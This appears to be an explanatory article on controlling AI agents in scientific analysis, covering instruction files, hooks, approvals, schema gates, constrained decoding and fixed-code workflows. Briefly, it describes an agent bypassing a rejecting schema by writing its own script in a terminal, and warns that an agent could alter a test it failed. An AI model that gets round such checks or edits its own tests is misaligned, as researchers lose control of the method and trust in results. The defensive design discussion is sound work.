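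Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are good places for preferences, tool names and background information. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites a study in which agent runs were 28.6% shorter in projects with an AGENTS.md file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that other evaluations have found higher costs or no measurable difference in correctness. Putting instructions in a file also lets a laboratory keep old versions and check later which instructions were in force.

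The model may not read the whole file, though. *Cortex* (2026) explains that Claude Code keeps the full project file in context on every turn but only a short description of each skill. It loads the rest when the agent or the user opens the skill, so even a careful protocol in a skill has no effect in a session where neither opens it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also describes a study of open-source projects by Yang, He and Zhou, in which agents without a reminder opened the project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

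A skill is text, so the model may read it and still not follow it. Adamidis and colleagues use skill files in their system, but only to tell the model how to call a typed tool. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* recommends supporting important rules with hooks, which are programs that the agent software runs at fixed points in a session. Repeating a rule through a hook makes compliance more likely, but a hook can also enforce the rule by blocking a forbidden tool call.

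### Why scientists still want conversation

A laboratory could avoid these problems by replacing the chat with a form, but researchers often don't know exactly what they want when they start. An experiment may give an unexpected result, or a new paper may suggest a different dataset. Working with medical researchers, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found that its discovery software proposed statistically surprising hypotheses that made little biological sense until experts added context.

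Usage data also show that scientists steer the work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. All three researchers work for OpenAI, and everyone in the sample had signed up for its academic plan.

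Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 industrial research experts, 17 from nine companies and one independent consultant. The experts wanted to describe goals in ordinary language and try alternatives quickly. One materials company estimated that about three-quarters of its formulation work involves small variations on known ingredients. The experts also expected any computation that enters the scientific record to be stable and repeatable. A chemistry team contrasted "playing with a chatbot" with the work its organisation depends on, and several companies wanted to check results by hand at first and check less only after the system had proved consistent.

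Strickland and colleagues sorted the interviews into 17 themes and report 527 mentions on the side of repeatable execution and 300 on the side of flexible conversation. These counts are much weaker evidence than the experts' own descriptions. A program assigned the themes by searching for keywords, so it could count "a reason to believe" as a remark about explainable AI. The 527 mentions also cover connecting to existing systems, automating tasks, cleaning data, security, scientific expertise and safety, and few of these are direct requests for the same result on every run.

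The study used a convenience sample. All the participants came through the customer network of Intellegens, a machine-learning company that employs most of the researchers. Six of the 18 experts worked for the same food-ingredients firm. Companies that already pay for such software may care more about repeatability than a small university group would.

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) reports related concerns from interviews with 17 academic researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. It groups the concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The researchers welcomed help with large datasets, code and paperwork, but checking the final answer wasn't enough for them. They might also need to know which sources an agent had left out, what information it had accessed and whether it had followed the method they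 requested. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) adds that all 17 work in the United States and that the interviews found no single boundary for acceptable use. Ai2 recruited them from an earlier survey network and itself builds AI tools for science, so this sample isn't representative either. Still, two quite different groups of scientists both wanted help from AI and control over the method.

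### When a person's approval helps

Nine of the ten stakeholders in the industrial interviews discussed human oversight, and one form of it is to have a person approve each action. But an approval given in chat can be as vague as any other message. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails after a message that only told it to continue. If the student's agent asks "Shall I go ahead with the fit?" and she says yes, she hasn't approved a particular curve or window.

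A written plan is better than an instruction given in conversation. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), an agent showed scientists a checklist of steps that they could inspect and change before it ran them. The plan still needs detail, because an item such as "fit the peaks" could mean either a Voigt fit or a Lorentzian one. Strickland and colleagues want people to approve the structured tool call itself. If a call reads `fit_peak(curve="Voigt", window_nm=60)`, a student who needs a 40 nm window can see the error before approving it. The software must then run the exact call she approved, because the settings could change if the model writes a new one.

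She also has to be able to judge it. The student knows why 60 nanometres is too wide, but her supervisor might not, and either of them would need a long time to check a call that runs a 300-line script. Approving every step is also impractical. The agents in *BixBench3* averaged 695 turns per task. At 30 seconds per approval, a person approving every turn would spend almost six hours on one analysis, and would probably stop reading carefully well before the end. It makes more sense to ask for approval only a few times, when the agent is about to set the method, exclude data or do something irreversible.

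## Checking each proposed action against a schema before it runs

A schema gate compares each action the model proposes with a machine-readable specification and blocks any action that doesn't fit. Because the gate is a program, it can check every action, while a person has time to check only a few carefully. It can catch a missing dataset or a negative window width every time, but not a poor choice between valid values, such as a 60-nanometre window for a spectrum that a 40-nanometre window would suit better.

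### From a request to a stored run

Strickland and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented dialogue about designing a superalloy, a metal that stays strong at very high temperatures. The system has a registry, a library of tools and workflows that have already passed automated checks.

1. The researcher asks for a new superalloy with low chromium.
2. The model searches the registry, which returns a ranked list of workflows, and the researcher picks "Alloy Design Pipeline v2.1".
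3. The model retrieves the workflow's parameter schema, which lists the required fields with their types and permitted ranges.
4. The model asks for what is missing. Here it needs to know which predictive model to use, which properties to aim for and what limits to put on the composition.
5. The researcher answers, and the software checks the values against the schema. If something is missing or invalid, the model asks again.
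6. The workflow runs and returns its accuracy statistics and the most promising compositions to the conversation.
7. The software stores the workflow definition, the final parameters, the times, the computing environment and any failures.

The schema requires somebody to turn "low chromium" into a number. The sample call sets the maximum at 12.0, which the researcher can see and object to. The call doesn't include a unit, so the schema would have to specify whether 12.0 is a percentage by weight or by number of atoms.

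The researcher then types "Try leave-one-out instead of 5-fold." Both methods test a predictive model on data it wasn't trained on. With 100 alloys, five-fold validation trains five models and tests each on the 20 alloys left out of its training. Leave-one-out trains 100 models and tests each on the one alloy left out. The software copies the earlier call, changes the one parameter, checks the call again and runs it. Any difference between the two results comes from the validation method or from randomness inside the workflow. If a language model had rewritten the whole program instead, it might also have changed the data-cleaning step.

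The sample schema for this tool accepts only five-fold, ten-fold and leave-one-out validation. If the call doesn't specify a validation method, the tool uses five-fold. The check would reject 20-fold validation, but it would accept any of the three listed methods, whether the researcher or the model chose it.

### When the schema is the only way to run anything

Strickland and colleagues call a system schema-described if it describes its tools with schemas but lets the model act without passing a check. A schema-gated system runs only calls that are to a specific version of a registered tool or workflow and fit the schema.

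Suppose the student's agent has a peak-fitting tool that accepts only Voigt curves, and also a terminal where it can run any command. If the tool rejects a Lorentzian fit, the agent can write and run its own fitting script, so the tool's strict schema doesn't control the analysis. To find out whether an agent can bypass its schemas this way, a laboratory can list every way the agent could start a computation, including terminals, notebooks and scripts that another program will run later.

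The strictness of the check also matters. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a server that checks types, units and numerical ranges before it sends any command to an instrument, and rejects fields that the schema doesn't list. Rejecting unlisted fields prevents an error that is easy to miss. If a model misspelled a setting as `windw_nm=40`, software that ignores unknown fields would use its default window, but the record would seem to show that the window had been set to 40 nanometres.

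### Constrained decoding

The server in that example rejects a bad call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. At each step, software works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking the schema and gives all the others a probability of zero. If $m_i$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the softmax formula becomes

$$p_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{z_j/T}}$$

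Suppose a tool accepts only two curve names, "Voigt" and "Lorentzian", and each name is a single token. The model gives "pseudo-Voigt" (a common approximation to the Voigt curve) a probability of 40%, "Voigt" 33% and "Lorentzian" 27%. Constrained decoding removes "pseudo-Voigt" and rescales the other two to 55% and 45%. Every call is now valid, but nearly half still use a different curve from the rest. The schema would have to list a single curve to remove this variation.

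Strickland and colleagues cite the strict mode of OpenAI's tool calls as an example of constrained decoding. Strict mode guarantees that a call has the right form, but not that its contents are correct. If a call requires a dataset identifier that the model lacks, the model can still make one up in the right format. Without constrained decoding, it might have left the field empty, and an ordinary check might have caught this and prompted a question to the researcher. A system that uses constrained decoding therefore also needs to check that the dataset exists, and to let the model respond with a question instead of a tool call.

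### Checking the whole workflow

Each call can be valid even when the calls don't work together. This is a simplified version of an example from Strickland and colleagues:

| Step | Proposed call | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `load_data("alloys")` | None, but the file has no column for creep life |
| 2 | `train_model(target="creep_life")` | Trains on a column that step 1 didn't load |
| 3 | `design_alloy(target="yield_strength")` | Needs predictions of a property that step 2 didn't model |

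Creep life is how long a metal lasts under load at high temperature, and yield strength is the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. Both are sensible targets, and both calls contain text where the schema requires text. A check of each call on its own would pass all three. The error would appear only when step 2 ran, and an agent might then train on some other column.

A workflow-level check looks at the complete plan before any step starts. In the proposed design it examines four things:

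- **Order.** The steps must form a graph without loops, as in a workflow manager.
- **Types.** The output of one step must be something that the next step accepts, such as a table or a trained model.
- **Parameters.** Every required setting must have a value, either from the researcher, from a default or from an earlier step.
- **Tools.** Every tool that the plan names must exist and be available.

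To check that a plan's steps can run in some order, software can repeatedly cross off any step whose dependencies have all been crossed off. If steps remain but none can be crossed off, the plan's dependencies contain a loop.

The type check may not catch the missing column, though. Strickland and colleagues' sample schema for a property predictor describes the input as a table with "dynamic" columns and the targets as a list of text. A table passed from step 1 to step 2 would match that description whatever columns it had. To find the error in advance, the gate would have to read the column names from the file and compare them with the targets. If an earlier step adds or removes columns, that step's schema would also have to specify which ones.

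A developer could instead wrap all three steps in one MCP tool. The model then can't connect the steps wrongly, but the researcher can't inspect the sequence inside the tool and the gate can't check it. With an explicit workflow, a researcher can replace one step and have the software check the whole plan again.

*SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, adds a repair loop. A validator checks that the steps are numbered consecutively, that each depends only on earlier steps and that each is assigned to an agent that exists. If it finds errors, it sends a list of them to the model, which writes a new plan. The validator checks only whether the plan can run, so a plan that passes may still fail to do what the user wanted.

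### How much variation remains

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, August 2026) tested how such restrictions affect repeated runs. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B, each did two artificial tasks. They calculated expected losses on 12 loans, four of which were deliberately invalid, and classified ten clauses of a contract. Both tasks had four steps in a fixed order. Dhage ran each combination of model and task 100 times without restrictions, then 100 times with one permitted tool per step, checks on each tool's output and a limited number of retries. A third set of 100 runs also required a plan that passed a schema check before the first tool call.

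The score was the share of runs whose complete trace exactly matched the most common one:

| Task and model | No restrictions | Fixed steps and tools | With a checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The tools, steps and outputs hardly varied, with or without restrictions. The middle column sometimes shows lower consistency with restrictions because the traces also included the model's plan in free text, where "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another counted as a mismatch.

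This also makes the last column less impressive than it looks. Once a plan passed the check, the software logged a standard version of it instead of the model's own words, so differences in wording could not appear in the trace. The models already completed 97–100% of the tasks without a checked plan, which left little room for improvement. The experiment mainly shows that a laboratory should decide which differences matter before it measures consistency.

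Runs with the full set of restrictions used 15–17% fewer tokens than unrestricted runs. Qwen was 14–25% faster with the restrictions, but Gemma was 41–47% slower. Dhage suspects that Gemma needed more attempts to write a valid plan, but didn't count the attempts.

*R-LAM* (2026) applies similar restrictions to scientific workflows. Dhage reports that the restrictions removed all variation from the traces without reducing accuracy, but the evaluation covered only one workflow and about five to ten runs.

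*ChatSpatial* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) provides a better test on scientific choices. The system puts more than 60 methods for spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many positions in a slice of tissue, behind 20 MCP tools. Each tool covers one kind of analysis, such as finding regions in the tissue, and the model picks the method from a fixed list in the tool's schema.

Three small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, each answered eight requests ten times at temperature 1, for 240 trials. The models chose the same tool for a given request every time. Settings with a fixed list of values matched the most common choice 75.7% of the time, and free-text settings matched it 58.3% of the time.

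The perfect score for tool choice is weak evidence that the model chooses methods consistently. Yang and colleagues wrote each request to match exactly one tool, and they expect vaguer requests to score lower. More importantly, the method is an argument in ChatSpatial, so a model that switched algorithms would still have chosen the same tool. The switch would lower only the 75.7% score, which covers method names and other settings with a fixed list of options.

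The 75.7% figure is also an average of 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 68.8% for Gemini and 58.3% for GPT-5 Mini. A laboratory using Haiku might conclude that the schema had solved the problem, while one using GPT-5 Mini would still see a lot of variation. The gap between 75.7% for fixed-list settings and 58.3% for free-text settings does not measure the effect of the schema, because free-text settings mostly hold dataset identifiers and column names, which may vary for other reasons. A fairer test would give the same setting a fixed list in one version of the tool and free text in another.

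Yang and colleagues also asked the models to write Python code for the same eight requests. On the six that Python libraries can handle, 42% of Gemini's programs and 15% of Haiku's had syntax errors. GPT-5 Mini produced no code for five of the eight requests. Some programs imported packages that don't exist. Typed tools prevent these errors, which is convenient, but a syntax error stops a program before it can produce a wrong result. The models had no documentation and no chance to run their code and fix it, so a current coding agent would probably do much better.

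### A review of twenty systems

Strickland and colleagues argue that existing software makes scientists choose between free conversation and controlled execution. To support this, they rated 20 systems on two five-point scales:

| Score | Execution determinism | Conversational flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generated code runs without a formal check | No conversational interface |
| 2 | Most checks happen during the run | Language helps with forms or searches |
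| 3 | Developers define the tools, with partial checks | Language helps to write a workflow, which then runs separately |
| 4 | Tool calls must pass a schema or type check | Language selects and configures tools through structured calls |
| 5 | An explicit workflow passes checks before it runs | Language or an agent drives actions with few restrictions |

Three language models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each scored every system in five separate sessions, 15 in all, using web searches and the same instructions. The researchers then confirmed the median scores themselves.

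Systems that scored high on one scale tended to score low on the other. Galaxy averaged 5 for determinism and 1.8 for flexibility, while autonomous agents in the style of AutoGPT averaged 1.9 and 5. Only two systems reached 3.5 on both. OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents, scored 4 on both scales in every session. Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate, which companies use to build agents and automate office work, averaged 4.4 for determinism and 3.9 for flexibility. (The main text of the article swaps these two figures, but the scores from the individual sessions give them in this order.)

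The trade-off is partly built into the scales, as Strickland and colleagues acknowledge. A system gets 5 for flexibility if it places few restrictions on what can be done through language, and 5 for determinism if it requires an explicit workflow that passes checks. Very few designs could satisfy both definitions. Strickland and colleagues describe the scores as rough positions rather than measurements of performance. Nobody ran the same analysis repeatedly on the 20 systems to see whether the results matched.

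The models' scores agreed closely on flexibility (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on determinism (0.80). Such agreement shows that the models apply the instructions similarly, but they can still share a mistake. Nextflow's average of 3.7 for determinism is hard to accept, because it runs explicit workflows yet scored below the Assistants API. Claude usually gave it 5, while the other two models usually gave it 3. Whether a system reaches the 3.5 boundary can also depend on which model scores it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, missed it with 3.3 for determinism but would have passed on Gemini's scores alone.

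OpenAI shut down the Assistants API, one of the two leading systems, on 26 August 2026 and replaced it with the Responses API, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*. With the new service, the developer's own code manages the loop of tool calls, so the developer must make sure that nothing runs without a check. The guide also lists computer use among the new features. Switching it on could let a model operate software outside the laboratory's typed tools.

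Copilot Studio is still available. *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026) describes new features for it in November, and the Microsoft page for *Built by makers* (Goode, 2026) still lists Power Automate among the company's current products. On 28 October, Microsoft (2026) announced a new name for the software that runs Copilot Studio's agents. The product has kept changing since the March review, so the review's scores may be out of date.

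Strickland and colleagues' proposed design didn't receive a score, and in March they were still building an internal test version. They hadn't measured how often researchers would need a missing tool, how long the questions would take or whether people would complete more work, and they call doing so the most urgent next step. Eight of the team's ten members work for the software vendor Intellegens. The proposed system isn't the company's existing product, but the company could benefit if customers come to want this kind of control.

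### Deciding where to put a check

A gate on every call can be stricter than necessary. An agent might try several ways of reading a badly formatted file, and nobody needs to control each attempt if the student gets the right table. In October 2026 Mandl and colleagues proposed a "controlled variation space", a part of a process in which the model may work differently each time. It starts from an approved state, such as a particular version of the data, and ends with a check that the result must pass before any later step may rely on it.

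Before the run, somebody defines which properties of the result matter. If $\pi(y)$ is the list of those properties for a result $y$, two results count as equivalent when the lists match:

$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

For the student, $\pi$ might include the curve, the window, the split between power laws, and the exponent, but not the names of variables in the code. If she forgot the measure of intensity, a run that used area could count as equivalent to one that used height, provided the exponents matched.

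Mandl and colleagues give a similar example from banking software, where an agent has to add a check on international bank account numbers. Two versions with different code pass all the tests and count as equivalent. The process rejects a third because it adds a library that isn't on the approved list. But no test covers whether lowercase account numbers are valid, so two accepted versions could treat the same customer differently.

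The conditions must also be fixed before the run, and the agent must not be able to change them, since it could otherwise alter a test it had failed. A schema gate can be one of these checks, and so can tests on the finished result or a person's approval.

Where to put the check depends on what could go wrong before it. Computations on a copy of the data are easy to discard, so one check at the end may be enough. The check has to come before any action that changes something outside the workspace or can't be undone. For actions that are both irreversible and hard to check, Mandl and colleagues recommend a person's approval or a process that doesn't call a language model while it runs. A model could still help beforehand by writing a deterministic program, which runs only after it passes validation.

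This is a sensible way to avoid blocking harmless differences, but it is still a proposal. Its main examples come from software development, and the researchers haven't tested whether it makes results more stable. They also have no general method for deciding which properties belong in $\pi$. That decision may be the hardest part in science, because an analysis choice that seems irrelevant can change the conclusion.

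### What a schema gate costs

The largest drawback is that researchers can only run what the registry contains. The student lets her fitting window follow the peak as it moves, but a tool might accept only a fixed width. A good system would report that it can't do what she asked. Letting the model choose the nearest valid setting would be worse, because the gate would then approve a different method from the one she wanted.

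Gaps are likely to be most common in new research, where standard tools don't exist yet. ChatSpatial covers more than 60 methods, but Yang and colleagues name BayesSpace and Giotto as notable omissions. A laboratory could let the model write code whenever a tool is missing, but computations could then bypass the schema. Running such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, would limit the damage it could do but wouldn't make the method more consistent. Strickland and colleagues leave open whether a system that allows such code can still offer useful guarantees.

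Somebody also has to maintain the registry. Every tool needs a schema, tests and version numbers, and an update to the underlying software can break the tool. Yang and colleagues expect to keep revising ChatSpatial's tools as the packages behind them change. This work is much more worthwhile for a routine analysis that many people run every week than for one that a single student will run twice. Language models can reduce the work by drafting schemas from existing code, as Strickland and colleagues suggest. Automated checks can catch an inconsistent draft, but they could miss a wrong default or a range that is too wide.

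Answering the questions also takes time, and a researcher who wants a quick look at some data may not want to fill in 20 parameters first. Software can save time by reusing the settings from the last run, as in the change to leave-one-out validation, or by supplying defaults. Defaults make runs more consistent, but they also make it easy to use a method that nobody in the conversation chose. The software could at least show the researcher the defaults before the first run.

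Some schemas include scientific advice. ChatSpatial's description of one setting recommends six neighbours for data from a common type of tissue slide and 10–15 for a method that measures single cells. This probably helps the model choose well, but the model may not follow it. The software could enforce the advice only if the schema also contained a rule linking the number of neighbours to the type of data.

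A valid workflow can still use the wrong method. In the superalloy example, the dataset might contain several samples from the same batch of metal. Leave-one-out validation would test the model on one sample after training it on nearly identical ones, so its predictions would look more accurate than they would be for a new alloy. The gate would let the run proceed because the schema permits leave-one-out and the data have the right type. To block it, someone who understood the problem would have to record which batch each sample came from and add a rule against splitting a batch between training and test data.

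## Keeping the method in fixed code

A schema gate blocks calls that don't match a tool's schema, but it doesn't control what the tool does with a call that matches. To keep an analysis the same from run to run, a laboratory also has to put the method into code that the model can't change. The laboratory can give the model a finished tool to call. It can have the model write down what the researcher wants and leave ordinary software to build the workflow. Or it can let the model write a program once, then test that program and rerun it without the model.

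### Thirty questions about one analysis

Adamidis and colleagues give the model ready-made tools. Their platform, FORTHought, had served eleven researchers at a research centre in Crete for about six months when they described it in May 2026. The tools include 22 typed functions that analyse photoluminescence spectra and another eight that measure repeating patterns in electron-microscope images of laser-processed surfaces.

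The first version of the spectrum tool contained several guesses about the student's method. The developers then asked her thirty questions over two sessions, and seven of her answers contradicted what they had built. These are some of the differences:

| Choice | First version of the tool | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | Lorentzian | Voigt |
| Fit window | The same at every power | Wider at high power, narrower at low power |
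| Intensity | Area under the fitted curve | Height of the peak |
| Power law | One for all the data | Two, split near 10 microwatts |
| Outlying points | Removes them automatically | Keeps them |
| Lowest acceptable $R^2$ | 0.95 | About 0.90, judged by eye |

($R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the data a fit accounts for.) The first version was as deterministic as the final one. It would have returned the same exponent every time, but by a method the student didn't use.

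Some habits don't translate exactly into code. The student decides by eye whether to accept a fit, so the developers set the tool's cutoff at 0.85 to approximate her judgment. She also fits each spectrum from scratch, whereas the tool uses the previous fit as its starting guess, which helps it find a solution. The developers kept this difference after checking that it didn't change the result.

The student used to spend about two weeks on the 21 power levels of one measurement campaign, and the tool takes minutes. Its exponent is within 0.02 of the one she gets by hand. Interviews for one analysis take at most three half-hour sessions, and writing the tool takes about an hour. Most of the work is testing the tool on real data, because each wrong guess has to be corrected and the researcher has to check the result again. The microscope tool took about a day from interview to validated use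 and replaced an analysis that took about two days by hand. Adamidis and colleagues report very positive feedback, but they haven't yet run a user study that measures errors and time saved.

A laboratory can also build tools around software it already trusts. *ADEPT* (George, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that teaches researchers to do this with Nextflow pipelines and programs such as BLAST, which searches for similar DNA or protein sequences.

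### Four runs on four platforms

To test reproducibility, Adamidis and colleagues gave one photoluminescence dataset and one plain-language request to FORTHought and to three commercial services. Each platform ran the analysis four times:

| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Exponent $b$ | 1.025 | 0.899–1.000 | 1.001–1.025 | About 0.24 |
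| Spread in peak intensity | Under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | – |
| Average time | 34 s | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 found one emission peak in its first run and two in each of the others, and it also changed how it modelled the background. Claude always found one peak but used a different fit window each time, between 122 and 145 nanometres wide. Gemini never converted the axis units, so it fitted the wrong part of the spectrum in every run.

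In most of these runs, Claude fitted the wrong feature in the spectrum. A researcher who checked only whether the exponent $b$ was stable would have missed this, because the four values differ by at most 0.024, which is less than the uncertainty of the fit (±0.027). All four would support much the same conclusion about how brightness grows with power.

Two of FORTHought's four output files matched byte for byte, but a third differed by one digit in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient because of floating-point arithmetic. The difference has no scientific importance, but a check that compares file hashes would fail.

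The comparison strongly favours FORTHought, because its tool contained the answers to thirty questions about this exact analysis and the commercial models received none of them. The comparison does show how much can vary when a scientist leaves those choices open. A harder test would give the commercial models the student's complete method in writing. The results also come from a single dataset, and Adamidis and colleagues don't claim that models that write their own code can never be reproducible.

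### The same tool with different arguments

Adamidis and colleagues describe the process with two equations:

$$x = m_\theta(D, P, S), \qquad R = T(D, x)$$

The model $m_\theta$ reads the data $D$, the prompt $P$ and the schema $S$, and chooses the arguments $x$. The tool $T$ then computes the result $R$. Since $T$ contains no randomness, two runs on the same data give the same result if the model picks the same arguments:

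$$x_i = x_j \;\Rightarrow\; T(D, x_i) = T(D, x_j)$$

If the model picks different arguments, the results may differ. For instance, the boundary between the student's two power laws is configurable, and moving it could change both exponents.

Four matching runs are weak evidence that $x$ never changes. If the model chose different arguments in one run out of five, four runs would all match 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). In the ChatSpatial experiment, the models always called the same tool but varied its settings.

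Some arguments also depend on the model reading something correctly. The microscope tool needs the magnification, which the model reads from the image's information bar and passes on as text such as "x40000". If the model read "x4000" instead and the tool accepted it, the measured spacings would be wrong by a factor of ten, even if the code had no errors.

Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model fewer arguments to fill in. The microscope tool requires only the file and the magnification, and by default it rejects extra settings such as a region of interest.

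### From a research question to a workflow

A single tool suits an analysis that always has the same steps. When the steps depend on the question, a model can translate the request into a fixed format, and ordinary code can then build the workflow from it. Balis and colleagues do this for the 1000 Genomes Project, a collection of human genomes from populations around the world.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare European and African populations in the HLA region, a stretch of chromosome 6. A language model, in what Balis and colleagues call the semantic layer, turns the request into a structured intent that lists the populations (EUR and AFR), the chromosome and the region. The model consults a knowledge layer of documents that experts write and maintain. One document maps "British" to the population code GBR, and another gives the start and end of the HLA region on chromosome 6. The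 deterministic layer is ordinary code that turns the intent into a DAG and runs it. The researcher approves the plan before the system sets up any computing resources, then approves the run before it starts.

Balis and colleagues' statement that identical intents always produce identical workflows needs a small qualification. The code sets the final number of parallel jobs only after downloading the data. For the HLA region, it first planned 100 jobs, then reduced this to 51 after counting the rows. The same intent could therefore produce a different DAG on a cluster with fewer processors, although the scientific analysis should stay the same.

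The model can still misread the request. Balis and colleagues tested this on 150 requests, after a genomics specialist had verified the correct intent of each. Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right for 44% of the requests without the expert documents and for 83% with them. GPT-5.4 improved from 39% to 80%. With the documents, both models were always right when the request used population codes or common names, but only 57% and 60% of the time when it contained an invalid term.

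These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the same request produces the same intent. A wrong intent can also produce a valid workflow. The approval step helps if the mistake is easy to see, such as the code for a different population, but few people would notice one wrong digit in a gene's coordinates.

The complete system correctly interpreted three further requests and ran all 220 resulting tasks without a failure. The language model took less than 15 seconds and cost under a tenth of a cent per request. The expert documents also save computing time, because they explain how to download part of a chromosome. Across six regions, this reduced the download from 21.6 to 1.69 gigabytes. The main drawback is that a laboratory moving to another field needs new documents and new code for building workflows.

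### Combining tested tools

A model can have more freedom if it arranges the steps but can't write the code inside them. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, April 2026) tested this approach with a system called ESFlow. Its 24 tools analyse rivers and land surfaces in E3SM, a computer simulation of the Earth's climate. The language model reads a catalogue of the tools and writes a file that lists the steps and connects them. An engine then checks the file against the catalogue and runs it. A typical 15-line file runs hundreds or thousands of lines of tested code.

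Six language models each attempted seven tasks of 3 to 23 steps. They tried each task four times with ESFlow and four times by writing a Python script, for 168 runs with each method. A run succeeded if its numbers matched a reference analysis bit for bit and it produced all the required plots. Zhou and colleagues called a run a silent failure if its output looked plausible but its numbers differed from the reference.

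They then returned the error message from every crashed run to the same model and let it attempt a repair, up to three times:

| Outcome | ESFlow, first attempt | ESFlow, after repair | Scripts, first attempt | Scripts, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 137 (82%) | 143 | 9 (5%) | 15 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

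Repair stopped 61 scripts from crashing, but only six became correct and 39 became silent failures. This happened because an error message can identify a missing file or a mismatched array, but not a bad scientific choice further down the script. For example, one of GPT-5's scripts ignored that coastal grid cells are partly ocean, a mistake that shifted its results by 1–2% but would not have triggered an error message.

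Different models often made the same mistake. In one task, five of the six averaged daily river flows into monthly ones before looking for extremes, which smooths out the extremes. Comparing scripts from two models would probably not have revealed the problem. ESFlow's tools handle units, weighting and averaging, so the models couldn't make these errors.

The models could still choose the wrong arguments. All eight of ESFlow's silent failures came from o4-mini, a small model. It mostly read "1985–1989" as a list of two years, so the tools analysed two years of data instead of five. The repair step didn't help because nothing crashed. The catalogue can also cause errors. During development, one entry listed several datasets for evapotranspiration (water that passes from land and plants into the air) without naming the variable inside each file, and every model tested guessed the wrong one.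 Listing a single dataset with its variable name solved the problem.

The 5% success rate for scripts probably understates how well models can generate code. The models wrote each script in one go, without inspecting the data or seeing intermediate results. Under a bit-for-bit standard, a different but defensible method also fails. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts would have given different numbers. A current coding agent would probably do better, but the increase in silent failures is still a good reason not to trust a script just because an agent has made it run.

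### Choosing the next step within a graph

*El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry system in which earlier results can affect the next step. Developers write a graph whose nodes are calculations and whose arrows show which calculations may follow each one. For example, after the software has optimised a molecule's shape, a language model can choose a frequency calculation, which checks that the shape is stable. The model can choose only steps that the graph allows at that point, and software checks the inputs before each calculation starts.

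Bai and colleagues compared it with their own earlier system, which divided the work among many agents, on six university-level exercises in quantum chemistry. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The average cost per task fell from $4.67 to $0.92, and the new system took about 7 minutes instead of 30. The average score rose from 88% to 91%, but people graded the old system and a language model graded the new one. The old system made 168 requests to the model per task and the new one made nine, so much of the saving may come from using fewer agents rather than from the fixed graph.

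The new system still gave inconsistent results. With GPT-5, the probability that at least one of three runs succeeded was 0.99, but the probability that all three succeeded was only 0.54. Both figures are consistent with a success rate of about 81% per run. GPT-4.1 often built cycloalkenes, which are carbon rings with a double bond, when an exercise asked for cycloalkanes, which have none. A typed graph can calculate the energy of such a molecule correctly without detecting that it is the wrong molecule.

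### Changing the code only between runs

Fixed code also needs repairs when it has to handle an unfamiliar file or program. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, let a language model help with the repairs but not with the statistics. Their system reruns published political science studies from the data and code the original researchers shared. Claude finds the files, interprets errors and decides which stage to run next, while code in R, Stata and Python computes all the estimates. When a study exposes a new problem, the model proposes a fix. If the fix works and passes review, it goes into the next version of the code. The numerical methods don't change during a run.

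In February 2026, Xu and Yang reported results for 92 studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating cause and effect without a randomised experiment. The system completed 87% of the studies from start to finish and exactly reproduced every targeted estimate in them, up to three per study. The others failed because their data or code was incomplete.

That perfect score doesn't predict how the system would do on studies it has never processed, because Xu and Yang kept adding rules as they found problems in this collection. For the 25 newest studies, they compared their estimates only with the output of the original code, not with the numbers in the published articles. Still, they had spent years on earlier projects of this kind, mostly working out how other people's code was organised, and a model seems well suited to that work.

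### Writing the program once

Each of these systems calls a language model during a run. A laboratory can avoid this by having a model write the analysis program once. People test the program, save it under a version number and run the same version on each new dataset. The arguments can go in a saved settings file, so the model can't change $x$ either.

The closest evidence comes from *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (July 2026), a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues on eight software projects, mostly in genomics. Agents rewrote, sped up or extended widely used scientific programs, so these projects were usually much larger than a single student's analysis. But the people running them also had to decide when to trust agent-written code.

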